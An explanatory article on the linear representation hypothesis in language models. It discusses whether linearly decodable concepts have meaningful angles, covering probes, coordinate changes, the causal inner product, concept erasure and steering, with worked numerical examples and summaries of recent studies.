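# Decodability and geometric structure: whether linearly readable concepts are orthogonal or form simplices

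## Concepts, vectors and probes in a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To do this, it turns the text into a vector, an ordered list of usually a few thousand numbers. A vector is also a point in a space, so one can ask geometric questions about it, such as which direction the point moves when a text switches from French to English, and what angle that direction makes with the one for male and female.

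The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Its weak form says only that a simple classifier can read a concept from the vector. Stronger forms also claim that concepts that vary independently lie at right angles, that a subcategory adds a component perpendicular to its parent category, and that the members of a category form a simplex, which is a triangle generalised to any number of corners. There is plenty of evidence for the weak form, but that evidence may not support these geometric claims.

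The idea behind the linear representation hypothesis predates today's language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that the word vectors of a recurrent network nearly satisfied king − queen = man − woman. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe as a tool for inspecting a network layer by layer. A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues popularized the hypothesis under that name. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

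### From a text to a prediction

The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then computes a vector for each token and revises it at each layer. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the final hidden state of a text x, which is the vector that the final layer produces at the last token.

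On the output side the model holds a second kind of vector, the unembedding vector γ(y), one for each token y in its vocabulary. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens and Gemma 256,000. The score of a token is the dot product λ(x)·γ(y): multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

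P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

The table below shows an example with four tokens and two dimensions. If a text gives λ(x) = (1, 0.5), the score of "king" is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

| Token | γ(y) | Score | Probability | Score after adding (0, −1) to λ(x) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
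| queen | (2, −1) | 1.5 | 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| man | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.5 | 0.03 |
| woman | (0, −1) | −0.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, because adding a constant to every score leaves them unchanged. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which here equals −1.

### Three senses of "linear"

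*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three things people can mean when they call a concept linear, then shows how they are connected.

One is the difference vector shared by word pairs for the same concept. In the table, γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) are both (0, −2), so adding the same vector turns the male word into the female word in each pair. In real models, the differences are only roughly equal. Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, including verb forms, translations and male to female, and measured how well each pair's difference aligned with the average difference of the other pairs for that concept. The pairs aligned much better than randomly drawn word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

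Another sense is a linear readout. If we already know that the next word is "king" or "queen", the log-odds above depend on λ(x) only through its dot product with (0, −2), so this one vector is enough to measure the concept. Park and colleagues found the same outside the toy example. They computed a French-to-Spanish vector from word pairs alone, and its dot product with λ(x) separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. The male-to-female vector did not separate them.

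Most readouts in the literature are instead linear probes, classifiers that learn weights w and a threshold from labelled examples. A probe assigns a text to the class if the dot product of w with the text's vector exceeds the threshold. A concept is decodable if such a probe works on examples it was not trained on. Lee and colleagues treat this as a fourth sense, linear separability, because the learned weights need not match any difference between word vectors.

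A probe's weights also don't have to match the concept direction, which is the direction the internal vector moves when the concept's value changes. Suppose the vectors for two texts about birds are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and those for two texts about mammals are (2, 0) and (3, 1). The average moves by (2, 0) from birds to mammals, so that is the concept direction. A probe with weights (1, −1) and threshold 1 computes 0 for both bird texts and 2 for both mammal texts, so it sorts them perfectly even though its weights point 45 degrees away from the concept direction.

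The remaining sense is intervention, in which adding a vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. The right-hand columns of the table show the effect of adding (0, −1). The probabilities of "king" and "queen" swap, as do those of "man" and "woman", but the combined probability of the two royal words stays at 0.88. In LLaMA-2, the most likely word after "Long live the" is "king". Park and colleagues added increasing multiples of a male-to-female vector to the hidden state, and at the largest multiple the top five words were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

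The theory connecting these senses relies on the softmax formula, so it covers only the final layer. Lee and colleagues observe that experiments with probes and added vectors tend to give their clearest results in the middle layers, where no such formula applies.

### Lengths, angles and coordinates

The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, so the angle is about 16 degrees. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. In the four-token vocabulary, the step from male to female is (0, −2) and the step from commoner to royal is (2, 0), so the gender and royalty directions are orthogonal.

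We can remove that right angle without changing the model's behaviour. If we replace every unembedding vector (a, b) with (a + b, b), "king" moves to (3, 1), "queen" to (1, −1), "man" to (1, 1) and "woman" to (−1, −1). To compensate, we replace the hidden state (1, 0.5) with (1, −0.5). The four scores are still 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and every probability is unchanged. But the step from male to female is now (−2, −2), while the step from commoner to royal is still (2, 0), so the angle between them is 135 degrees.

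The same is true of real models. As Park and colleagues point out, training depends on the two sets of vectors only through the softmax probabilities, so it does not single out one set of coordinates. There is therefore no obvious reason for angles in the resulting coordinates to be meaningful. Measuring angles requires choosing an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles in a space, and the ordinary dot product is one of many.

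One way to choose starts from how the vectors are spread out. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the coordinates tend to rise together and zero when they have no linear relation. In the original vocabulary, the deviations from the mean (1, 0) are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so each coordinate has variance 1 and their covariance is 0. In the slanted version, the variances are 2 and 1, and the covariance is 1.

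Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that makes every variance 1 and every covariance 0. Whitening the slanted vocabulary restores the original square, up to a rotation or reflection, including the right angle between gender and royalty. Measuring angles with the inverse of the covariance matrix has the same effect. In practice, Park and colleagues estimate their causal inner product this way. Concepts that can vary separately are meant to be orthogonal under that inner product.

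Whitening restored the right angle because every combination of gender and royalty occurs exactly once among the four tokens. If we remove "queen" from the vocabulary and whiten the other three tokens, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two steps meet at 60 degrees.

That triangle is a simplex, the shape spanned by k points, none of which lies in the flat space through the others. Two points span a segment, three a triangle, and four a tetrahedron. The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) do not form a simplex with three corners because they lie on one line. A simplex is regular when all its corners are equally far apart. For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form a regular simplex because each pair is √2 apart.

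### Categories from WordNet

Testing a law about categories and subcategories requires a list of them that does not come from the model. The usual source is WordNet, a database of English that held more than 118,000 word forms when Miller (1995) described it. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, called synsets, and links the synsets by relations. The relevant relation here is "is a", as in "a maple is a tree" and "a tree is a plant". The more general term is called the hypernym and the more specific one the hyponym. Since a noun synset usually has just one hypernym, these links arrange the nouns in a hierarchy.

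In their 2024 paper, Park and colleagues built a concept from each synset in this hierarchy by collecting its words and those of every synset below it, then adding plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. The mammal set, which includes "dog", therefore lies entirely inside the animal set. They kept the 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also uses WordNet's hypernym links as its working definition of a semantic hierarchy.

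Some words in the sets are ambiguous, since about 17% of WordNet's words have more than one sense. For example, "bat" appears among both the mammals and the artifacts, but a token has only one unembedding vector for all its senses.

### What depends on the angles

Suppose one probe detects texts about mammals, another detects texts about birds, and both are nearly always right on new examples. Does their accuracy imply anything about the angle between the vectors for "mammal" and "bird", or about the angle between the vector for "animal" and the vector from "animal" to "mammal"?

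*LEACE* (2023), which studies how to make a concept unreadable, proves that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. Linear decodability therefore requires only that the averages differ, and places no condition on angles.

Researchers nonetheless use angles routinely, most often as cosines between concept vectors. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts, such as honesty versus deception, by subtracting the average internal vector of stories about one pole from that of stories about the other. They use cosines to detect a concept in new text and to map all the concepts, linking those that have high cosines with each other.

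Their figures show that a vector can classify stories well even when its direction is unreliable. With eight stories per pole, the vectors ranked a story from the right pole above one from the wrong pole 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. But two vectors for the same concept, computed from separate batches of eight stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. More data mostly fixes this, with similarity exceeding 0.9 at 128 stories per pole, but a researcher who checked only the classification would not have noticed that the directions disagreed.

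*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) compares two vectors for each of a set of mathematical concepts: the average difference that marks texts about the concept, and the direction that most strongly raises the probability of the concept's name. In one 7-billion-parameter model, their cosines lay between −0.06 and 0.11, so Gangloff calls the two nearly orthogonal. These cosines use the ordinary dot product in that model's coordinates, and another inner product could give different values.

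The angle between concept directions also affects what happens when one concept is deleted. The simplest method is orthogonal projection, which removes the part of a vector that lies along the concept direction. Deleting gender from (1, 0.5) in the original four-token space leaves (1, 0), with royalty unchanged. If the two directions were 45 degrees apart, the same operation would shorten the royalty direction to about 71% of its length. Earlier erasure methods assumed orthogonal projection. *LEACE* shows that the smallest sufficient edit is in general an oblique (slanted) projection, found by whitening the data, projecting in the whitened space and undoing the whitening. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) still uses LEACE as its main method for erasing a concept across a whole dataset.

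A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a feature dictionary, which is a long list of directions, and describes each internal vector as a sum of a few of them. It detects each feature by a dot product, so two features that are not orthogonal can affect each other's readings. Some overlap is unavoidable when the list has more directions than the space has dimensions. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, and three directions spread as widely as possible still have pairwise cosines of −0.5. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that a concept can be linearly present without having its own orthogonal direction, and that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting texts may contain traces of whatever else occurred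 in them.

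## What a successful linear probe establishes

A successful linear probe does not determine the angles between concepts, because a change of coordinates can alter almost all of them without changing any of the probe's predictions.

### Changing the angles but not the predictions

Write h for the internal vector of a text and w for the weights of a probe, which scores the text by w·h. Take any invertible matrix A, meaning any linear change of coordinates that can be undone. Replace every h with Ah, and replace w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose (the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped). The new score is

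(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h.

The score is the same for every text, so the probe gets the same answers right and wrong as before. But a concept direction v is a difference between internal vectors, so it becomes Av. The angle between Au and Av usually differs from the angle between u and v. For any two concept directions that do not lie on one line, some A puts them at 90 degrees and another puts them at 10. Having a perfect probe for each concept is equally compatible with both angles.

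*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear map preserves the dimension of a subspace, but only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale preserve cosines, right angles and the ranking of directions by variance.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the last hidden layer of small image classifiers by an invertible matrix and the final weights by its inverse. In a network for handwritten digits, no output score changed by more than about 0.000015 and every prediction stayed the same. But the cosine between two images' hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and typically one or two of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed. In a network for small colour photographs, Cain used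 a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others. About 37% of the images then had a different nearest neighbour, though the predictions were again identical.

A trained model has one particular set of coordinates, so its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they want to see the same angles in other training runs before anyone attributes them to more than that one run. A transformer, the standard design for language models, also doesn't permit every A at every point, because its normalisation layers rescale vectors by their ordinary length, which most matrices would change. The query and key vectors that govern attention do have this freedom, since multiplying the queries by a matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose preserves all their dot products. But that operation doesn't change the residual stream, the running vector that each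 layer reads and updates, where most probing takes place. Angles there may well be meaningful, but the accuracy of a probe isn't evidence about them.

A more technical objection is that most researchers fit probes with a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and that sum changes when w becomes A⁻ᵀw. A penalised probe refitted to the vectors Ah will therefore not exactly match the transformed version of the old one. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) builds on the related observation that changes that preserve decoding accuracy closely match those that preserve a point cloud's shape. How easily penalised probes learn many different tasks therefore gives some information about geometry, but a high score for one concept gives very little, because the transformed probe exists for any invertible A.

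### Two concepts at 60 degrees

Suppose a model stores two yes-or-no concepts in two dimensions as h = s1·a + s2·b. Here s1 and s2 are each +1 or −1, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.866). Two probes, w1 = (1, −0.577) and w2 = (0, 1.155), recover the concepts exactly:

| s1 | s2 | h | w1·h | w2·h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1.5, 0.866) | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (0.5, −0.866) | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−0.5, 0.866) | −1 | +1 |
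| −1 | −1 | (−1.5, −0.866) | −1 | −1 |

The concepts vary freely, since all four combinations occur, and both probes are perfect. Yet the concept directions a and b are 60 degrees apart, because a·b = 0.5 and both have length 1. The probe directions w1 and w2 are 120 degrees apart, because w1·w2 = −0.667 and both have length 1.155, which gives a cosine of −0.5. For each probe to be unaffected by the other concept, w1 has to be orthogonal to b and w2 has to be orthogonal to a, so the angle between the probes widens as the angle between the concept directions narrows. The two angles always add up to 180 degrees in this construction, so they are equal only when both are 90 degrees.

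Now let A be the matrix whose rows are w1 and w2. Then Ah is (s1, s2), the four points form a square, and both angles are 90 degrees. Every probe score in the table is unchanged.

The angle between probes is even less constrained if they only have to put each text on the correct side of zero. Any weight vector pointing between −60 and 30 degrees from the horizontal axis classifies s1 perfectly, and any between 30 and 120 degrees classifies s2 perfectly, so two perfect classifiers for these concepts could be almost parallel or almost opposite.

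### Encoding and decoding directions

The vector a is a concept direction, also called an encoding direction, and w1 is a decoding direction, which recovers s1 from the internal vector. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) describes how the two are related, using a model from earlier work on explaining classifiers. In this model, an internal vector is x = αs + βd, where α is the strength of the concept, s is its encoding direction, and βd is a distractor, meaning variation unrelated to the concept. A filter w recovers α if w·s = 1 and w·d = 0, so w depends partly on the distractor even though s does not.

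Brain imaging has the same problem. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, consider two voxels, the small volumes in which a scanner measures activity. The first contains a signal plus noise, and the second contains only noise, which is correlated with the noise in the first. A good decoder gives the second voxel a large negative weight, because subtracting it cancels the noise. A researcher who assumed that large weights show where the brain encodes the signal would wrongly include the second voxel. The earlier probe for birds and mammals, with weights (1, −1), worked the same way.

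It is possible to get from a filter back to an encoding direction, given data. If z = w·x is the filter's output, the estimate is

s = cov(x, z) / var(z),

the covariance of each coordinate with the output, divided by the output's variance. In the 60-degree example z is s1, whose variance is 1, and averaging s1·h over the four rows gives (1, 0), which is a.

This works because all four combinations are equally common. If s1 and s2 agreed in three texts out of four, the same formula would give a + 0.5b, about 19 degrees away from a, even though w1 would still be perfect. So the estimated direction of a concept depends on which concepts occur together in the researcher's texts, and the same is true of a plain difference of averages.

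The distinction matters most for interventions. Adding a to h raises the score for s1 by 1 and does not change the score for s2. Adding w1 raises the score for s1 by 1.33 but lowers the score for s2 by 0.67. Yao and colleagues note that researchers often compare probe weights with difference vectors by cosine, or add the weights to a model's internal vectors, because a computer stores both as lists of the same length. They prove that no rule for converting one into the other works in every set of coordinates. The conversion needs an inner product, and the causal inner product is one proposed choice.

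### Fitting labels that mean nothing

A probe can also succeed because it has enough weights to fit any labels. In d dimensions, it has d weights and a threshold, so d + 1 adjustable numbers. Suppose it is trained on d + 1 points in general position (not all in one flat space of lower dimension), each labeled +1 or −1 arbitrarily. Fitting every label exactly means solving d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, and general position guarantees a solution.

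Three points in a plane that aren't on one line can therefore be split according to any of their eight labellings. With four points, some labellings can't be separated by a line. In the table above, for example, no line separates the rows where s1 and s2 agree from the rows where they differ. The number of points that can be split according to any labelling grows with the dimension. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has internal vectors with 2,304 entries, so a probe can usually fit any labels on 2,305 texts. With twice as many texts, exactly half of all possible labellings are still separable if no 2,305 of the points lie in a lower-dimensional flat space.

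*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) describes a similar problem in comparing networks. When a network has at least as many dimensions as the dataset has examples, any similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation. Linear structure alone then cannot distinguish a meaningful arrangement of examples from an arbitrary one.

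The standard remedy is to test the probe on held-out data, examples it was not fitted to. A probe that fits coin-flip labels on its training texts gets about half of the labels on new texts right. Held-out data can still be too similar to the training data, however. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder that learns to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It will pass a test on new recordings of neural responses to the same two photographs, even if the recordings come from the retina, where the two categories are entangled. To show that a brain region separates cats from dogs, the test must use photographs of other cats and dogs.

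A probe trained on text can do well by memorising one label per word. If "run" is a verb in the training texts, for example, it will usually be a verb in the test texts too. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this effect. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) applies the method by giving each word type a random label that stays the same in every text. The random labels are drawn in the same proportions as the real ones. The researcher fits one probe to the real labels and another to the random labels, and the difference between their held-out scores is the probe's selectivity. If a probe scored 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the control task, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and most of its success could be memorisation.

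Selectivity corrects for what the probe can memorise, but it doesn't establish that training produced the structure the probe uses. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) fitted a probe for the day of the year to an untrained version of Pythia 1.4B, an open language model. The probe's predictions accounted for 95.6% of the variation (R² = 0.956). The input already contained the date, and the random weights had evidently preserved it in a form that a linear probe could use.

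### Trained and random networks

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, investigated how far this goes, mainly in vision models. They start from a result about random features. Suppose each coordinate of a vector is some fixed random nonlinear function of the input, such as the cosine of a random combination of pixels. A weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate any sufficiently smooth property of the input. To read k properties with a mean squared error of at most ε, and a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

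d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

random features. Here K bounds the size of each feature and R measures how complicated the properties are. No training enters into this, so with enough dimensions a successful probe is what one should expect by default.

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with a much stronger condition, which they call a linear world model. Let z be the factors that generated the images, such as the positions of objects, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1. The network's vector must then be

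f = Wz + μ + ε,

where μ is a constant, ε is a remainder uncorrelated with z, and the remainder has little variance compared with Wz. In short, the factors have to account for most of what varies in the representation.

Kutluozen and colleagues test this by running the probe backwards. Reverse R² is the share of the variance of the representation f that a linear function of the factors z can predict. If f consists of two factors plus 98 unrelated coordinates, all with variance 1, an ordinary probe recovers both factors perfectly, but reverse R² is only 2/100. Reverse R² also has an upper limit that varies between networks, because k factors cannot explain more variance than the top k principal components, the perpendicular directions in which f varies most. They therefore also report reverse R² as a fraction of that limit.

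A simulation with a known answer tested the measure. It passed two random numbers through 256 fixed random cosines and fed the result to a small neural network of adjustable width. With random weights, the two numbers were almost perfectly readable once the width reached about 100. At width 1,024, an untrained network and a network trained to output the numbers both had a probe R² of 1.000. Reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.78 for the trained one, or 0.99 if training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty favours representations in which the numbers account for most of the variance. In plots, the network trained with the full penalty represented the square of possible inputs as a flat sheet, while the random network bent it into a saddle along directions the probe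 did not use.

The test on real vision models used a set of synthetic scenes called SVG-World. Each scene contains four people and two animals at random positions. A program draws 10,000 scenes in an underwater style and 10,000 in a Western style, using the same set of factors for both. The main model was DINOv3-B/16, which Meta trained on unlabelled images. It represents each image as 768 numbers. A probe predicted the twelve position coordinates from these numbers with an average R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights.

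Part of that gap came from the fitting method. The random features had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so a fixed penalty on the probe's weights lowered their scores more. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty separately for each network, the random network's score rose to 0.66, while the trained network's rose less, to 0.91. Reverse R² barely changed. On the underwater scenes, the trained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the random one 5%. The factors also lay among the trained model's highest-variance directions. In that model, 17 principal components contained 90% of the variance that the positions could predict, compared with 55 to 59 in the random versions.

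The transfer test measured whether a probe fitted to one style would work on the other. It used the model's vectors averaged over all patches of the image, and scored the probe by the correlation between predicted and true positions. Within a style, the correlation averaged 0.91 for the trained model and 0.51 for the random one. Across styles, it fell to 0.65 and 0.23. The gap between the models stayed at about 0.4, and it was larger for the animals, at about 0.76 against roughly zero. But these correlations measure only whether the predictions rise and fall with the true positions. Without recalibration, the transferred probe's R² was −58.8, far worse than guessing the average every time. After rescaling on half of the new style, it was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

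The table gives results for seven models, with the trained version first and the random version second in each cell. These results use the separately chosen penalties and a single summary vector per image, so the DINOv3-B/16 transfer figure differs from the one above.

| Model | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
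| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Some models with random weights did surprisingly well. An untrained CLIP transferred between styles almost as well as the trained one. An untrained ResNet-50, an older convolutional design, beat its trained version on both the ordinary probe and the transfer test. Among the three DINOv3 models, the largest had better probe scores than the smallest, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of its variance. A model can therefore have better probe scores than another even if its representation is further from the strict condition.

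Results on photographs were similar to those on the synthetic scenes. On 40 attributes of celebrity portraits, trained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling and random ones 7% to 11%. On simpler images, random models could score higher than trained ones. In 3D Shapes, where each picture shows one object in a plain room, both versions of DINOv3-B/16 had a probe R² of 0.96, but reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained model and 0.67 for the random one. Raw pixels scored 0.84. When a few factors determine most of an image, a network that only preserves its input will look like a linear world model. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary for a linear world model of the chosen factors, but not sufficient.

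Unlike probe accuracy, reverse R² also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. In the example with 98 unrelated coordinates, dividing those coordinates by 100 would raise reverse R² from 0.02 to above 0.99, while a probe with suitably adjusted weights would be just as accurate as before. The comparison with random weights is informative because both networks have the same architecture and are measured the same way, but the absolute values depend on the choice of scale.

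A perfect score would not determine the angles between concepts either. The model with concepts at 60 degrees satisfies the definition of a linear world model exactly, with a and b as the columns of W and no remainder, so its reverse R² is 1. The condition requires the factors to dominate the representation, but they can do so at any angle.

### Readable but unused

What a probe can read can also differ from what the model uses to produce its answers. Fadnavis and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B how many days lie between two dates, which it answered correctly 42% of the time. A probe recovered the day of the year from an early layer with an R² of 0.98. Removing the probe's directions from the internal vectors lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, about as much as removing random directions. They then used an optimisation method to search the same layer for directions that the answers depended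 on. Removing the four directions it found reduced accuracy to zero.

They also measured the angle between the two sets of directions and got 88 degrees. This adds little to the removal experiment, because the angle depends on the choice of coordinates and two random planes in that many dimensions would usually be about as close to orthogonal.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that deleting a probe's direction need not delete the information the probe read. In the 60-degree example, projecting out w1 leaves (0.5·s1 + s2)·b, which still contains s1, and a new probe with a suitable threshold gets s1 right in three of the four cases. In the language models that *Refit the Probe* tested, erasing the whole readable subspace damaged performance, so those models were using the readable information. The date experiment shows that Gemma did not need the probe's particular directions, but it leaves open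 whether the model needed the information about the date.

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a milder version in BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. For each function, they computed the direction from the average image vector to the average text vector, then removed it while the model worked on text-only problems. Removing the direction for image generation hurt spatial problems, such as following directions on a grid, 16.8 points more than it hurt logic problems. A probe along the direction for image understanding reached an accuracy of 0.73, but removing that direction hurt performance broadly, not just on spatial problems. The model therefore relied on this direction, but not as a dedicated store of spatial information.

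*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested whether the direction a probe uses to read a variable can also steer the model, using Pythia models of six sizes at eight stages of training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, a probe could already read the target variable almost perfectly at every size. Xun then added the probe's weight vector to the model's internal vectors to push the model towards the correct answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, the effect was no larger than that of random directions, and stronger pushes made no difference. Of the other five, four early combinations moved away from the correct answer and only one moved towards it. The experiment shows that decoding directions steer the model poorly, but a concept direction estimated from differences between texts might have worked better.

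The features a probe relies on sometimes also affect the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a model's internal vectors into features, then compared the features a probe relied on with those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Changing the features that only the probe used altered the probe's reading but not the model's answers, while changing a smaller group of shared features consistently altered both.

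## The inner product that makes freely varying concepts orthogonal

Training does not determine the angles between concepts, so measuring them requires some other reason to prefer one inner product. In 2023, Park and colleagues based their choice on facts about language rather than on the model. A word can switch from English to French whether it refers to a man or a woman, so a word's language and gender can each vary freely without changing the other. Their causal inner product makes every such pair of concepts orthogonal.

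This definition requires freely varying concepts to be orthogonal, so finding right angles under an inner product chosen to produce them would show nothing new. An experiment can, however, test the method for estimating the inner product. Park and colleagues estimate it from the whole vocabulary, without fitting it to the concepts they then measure, so those concepts could turn out not to be orthogonal under the estimate.

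### What training leaves open

Replace every unembedding vector γ with Aγ + β and every hidden state λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and β any fixed vector. The new score of a token is

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ + β) = λ·γ + (A⁻ᵀλ)·β.

The last term is the same for every token, so the probabilities don't change. The slanted four-token vocabulary was an example with β = 0. Because β is arbitrary, the origin of the unembedding space has no meaning, and only differences between unembedding vectors matter.

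Every inner product has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The dot product is the case M = I, the identity matrix. In d dimensions, M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. The smallest LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, has d = 4,096, so choosing an inner product means choosing about 8.4 million numbers that the training objective does not constrain.

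An inner product computed from the unembedding vectors themselves can at least give the same angles in all coordinates. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of these vectors. The change of coordinates turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, and

(Au)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

A therefore doesn't change angles measured with Σ⁻¹, but other inner products share this property. For example, weighting each token by its frequency in text before computing the covariance also gives angles that A doesn't change. These angles generally differ from those under Σ⁻¹, so we need an argument about concepts to choose between the two inner products.

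### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a hidden variable that the text influences and that influences the next word. They specify it by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male⇒female, these include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". The arrow fixes the sign, so female⇒male points in the opposite direction.

Two concepts are causally separable if a word exists for every combination of their values. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot be switched to French and to Russian at once. Separability depends on the words of a language, regardless of whether the model represents the two concepts as related.

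A concept has a direction g in the unembedding space if, for every word pair, the second word's vector minus the first's is a positive multiple of g. Then g is also a readout, as with "king" and "queen" earlier, because the log odds of the second word against the first are c(λ·g), where c is a positive number that depends on the pair. A trained probe could use a correlation such as French texts being mostly about men, but g would not pick it up because g comes only from word pairs.

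### Turning a readout into a steering vector

The hidden state has a direction of its own for each concept. Park and colleagues define it with pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", which differ in the probability of one concept and in nothing else. Call this direction v. If g1 is the readout for gender and g2 the readout for any separable concept, they prove that v must satisfy

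v·g1 > 0 and v·g2 = 0.

Adding a multiple t of v to the hidden state leaves the log odds for the other concept unchanged, because v·g2 = 0 makes c(λ·g2 + t v·g2) equal to c(λ·g2). The log odds for gender rise steadily with t. This makes v a steering vector, and it generally differs from the readout g1.

In the slanted vocabulary, the step from male to female is g1 = (−2, −2), and the step from commoner to royal is g2 = (2, 0). Adding g1 to the hidden state would change the log odds of royalty by g1·g2 = −4, which cuts the odds of a royal word by a factor of about 55. A vector that keeps those odds unchanged must have a first coordinate of zero, so v points along (0, −1) rather than along g1.

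The causal inner product turns g1 into the direction of v with one matrix multiplication. The covariance matrix of the slanted vocabulary has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying gives Mg1 = (0, −2), which points along v. Also, g1ᵀMg2 = 0, so g1 and g2 are orthogonal under the causal inner product, although they are not under the ordinary dot product.

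The same step works for any causal inner product. The product of Mg1 with g1 is positive because M gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length, and the product of Mg1 with g2 is zero by the definition of the causal inner product. So Mg1 meets both conditions for a steering vector. The theorem's claim that this is the only such direction requires d − 1 other concepts that are each separable from gender and whose directions, together with g1, span the whole space. For LLaMA-2, that means 4,095 other concepts.

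A causal inner product may not exist. A d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so if more than 4,096 freely varying concepts each have a direction in LLaMA-2's 4,096-dimensional space, no M can make them all orthogonal. But for any 27 linearly independent directions, some M makes them orthogonal, whatever they mean, so finding that concept directions are orthogonal under M is informative only if M was chosen without using those directions.

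### Estimating it from the vocabulary

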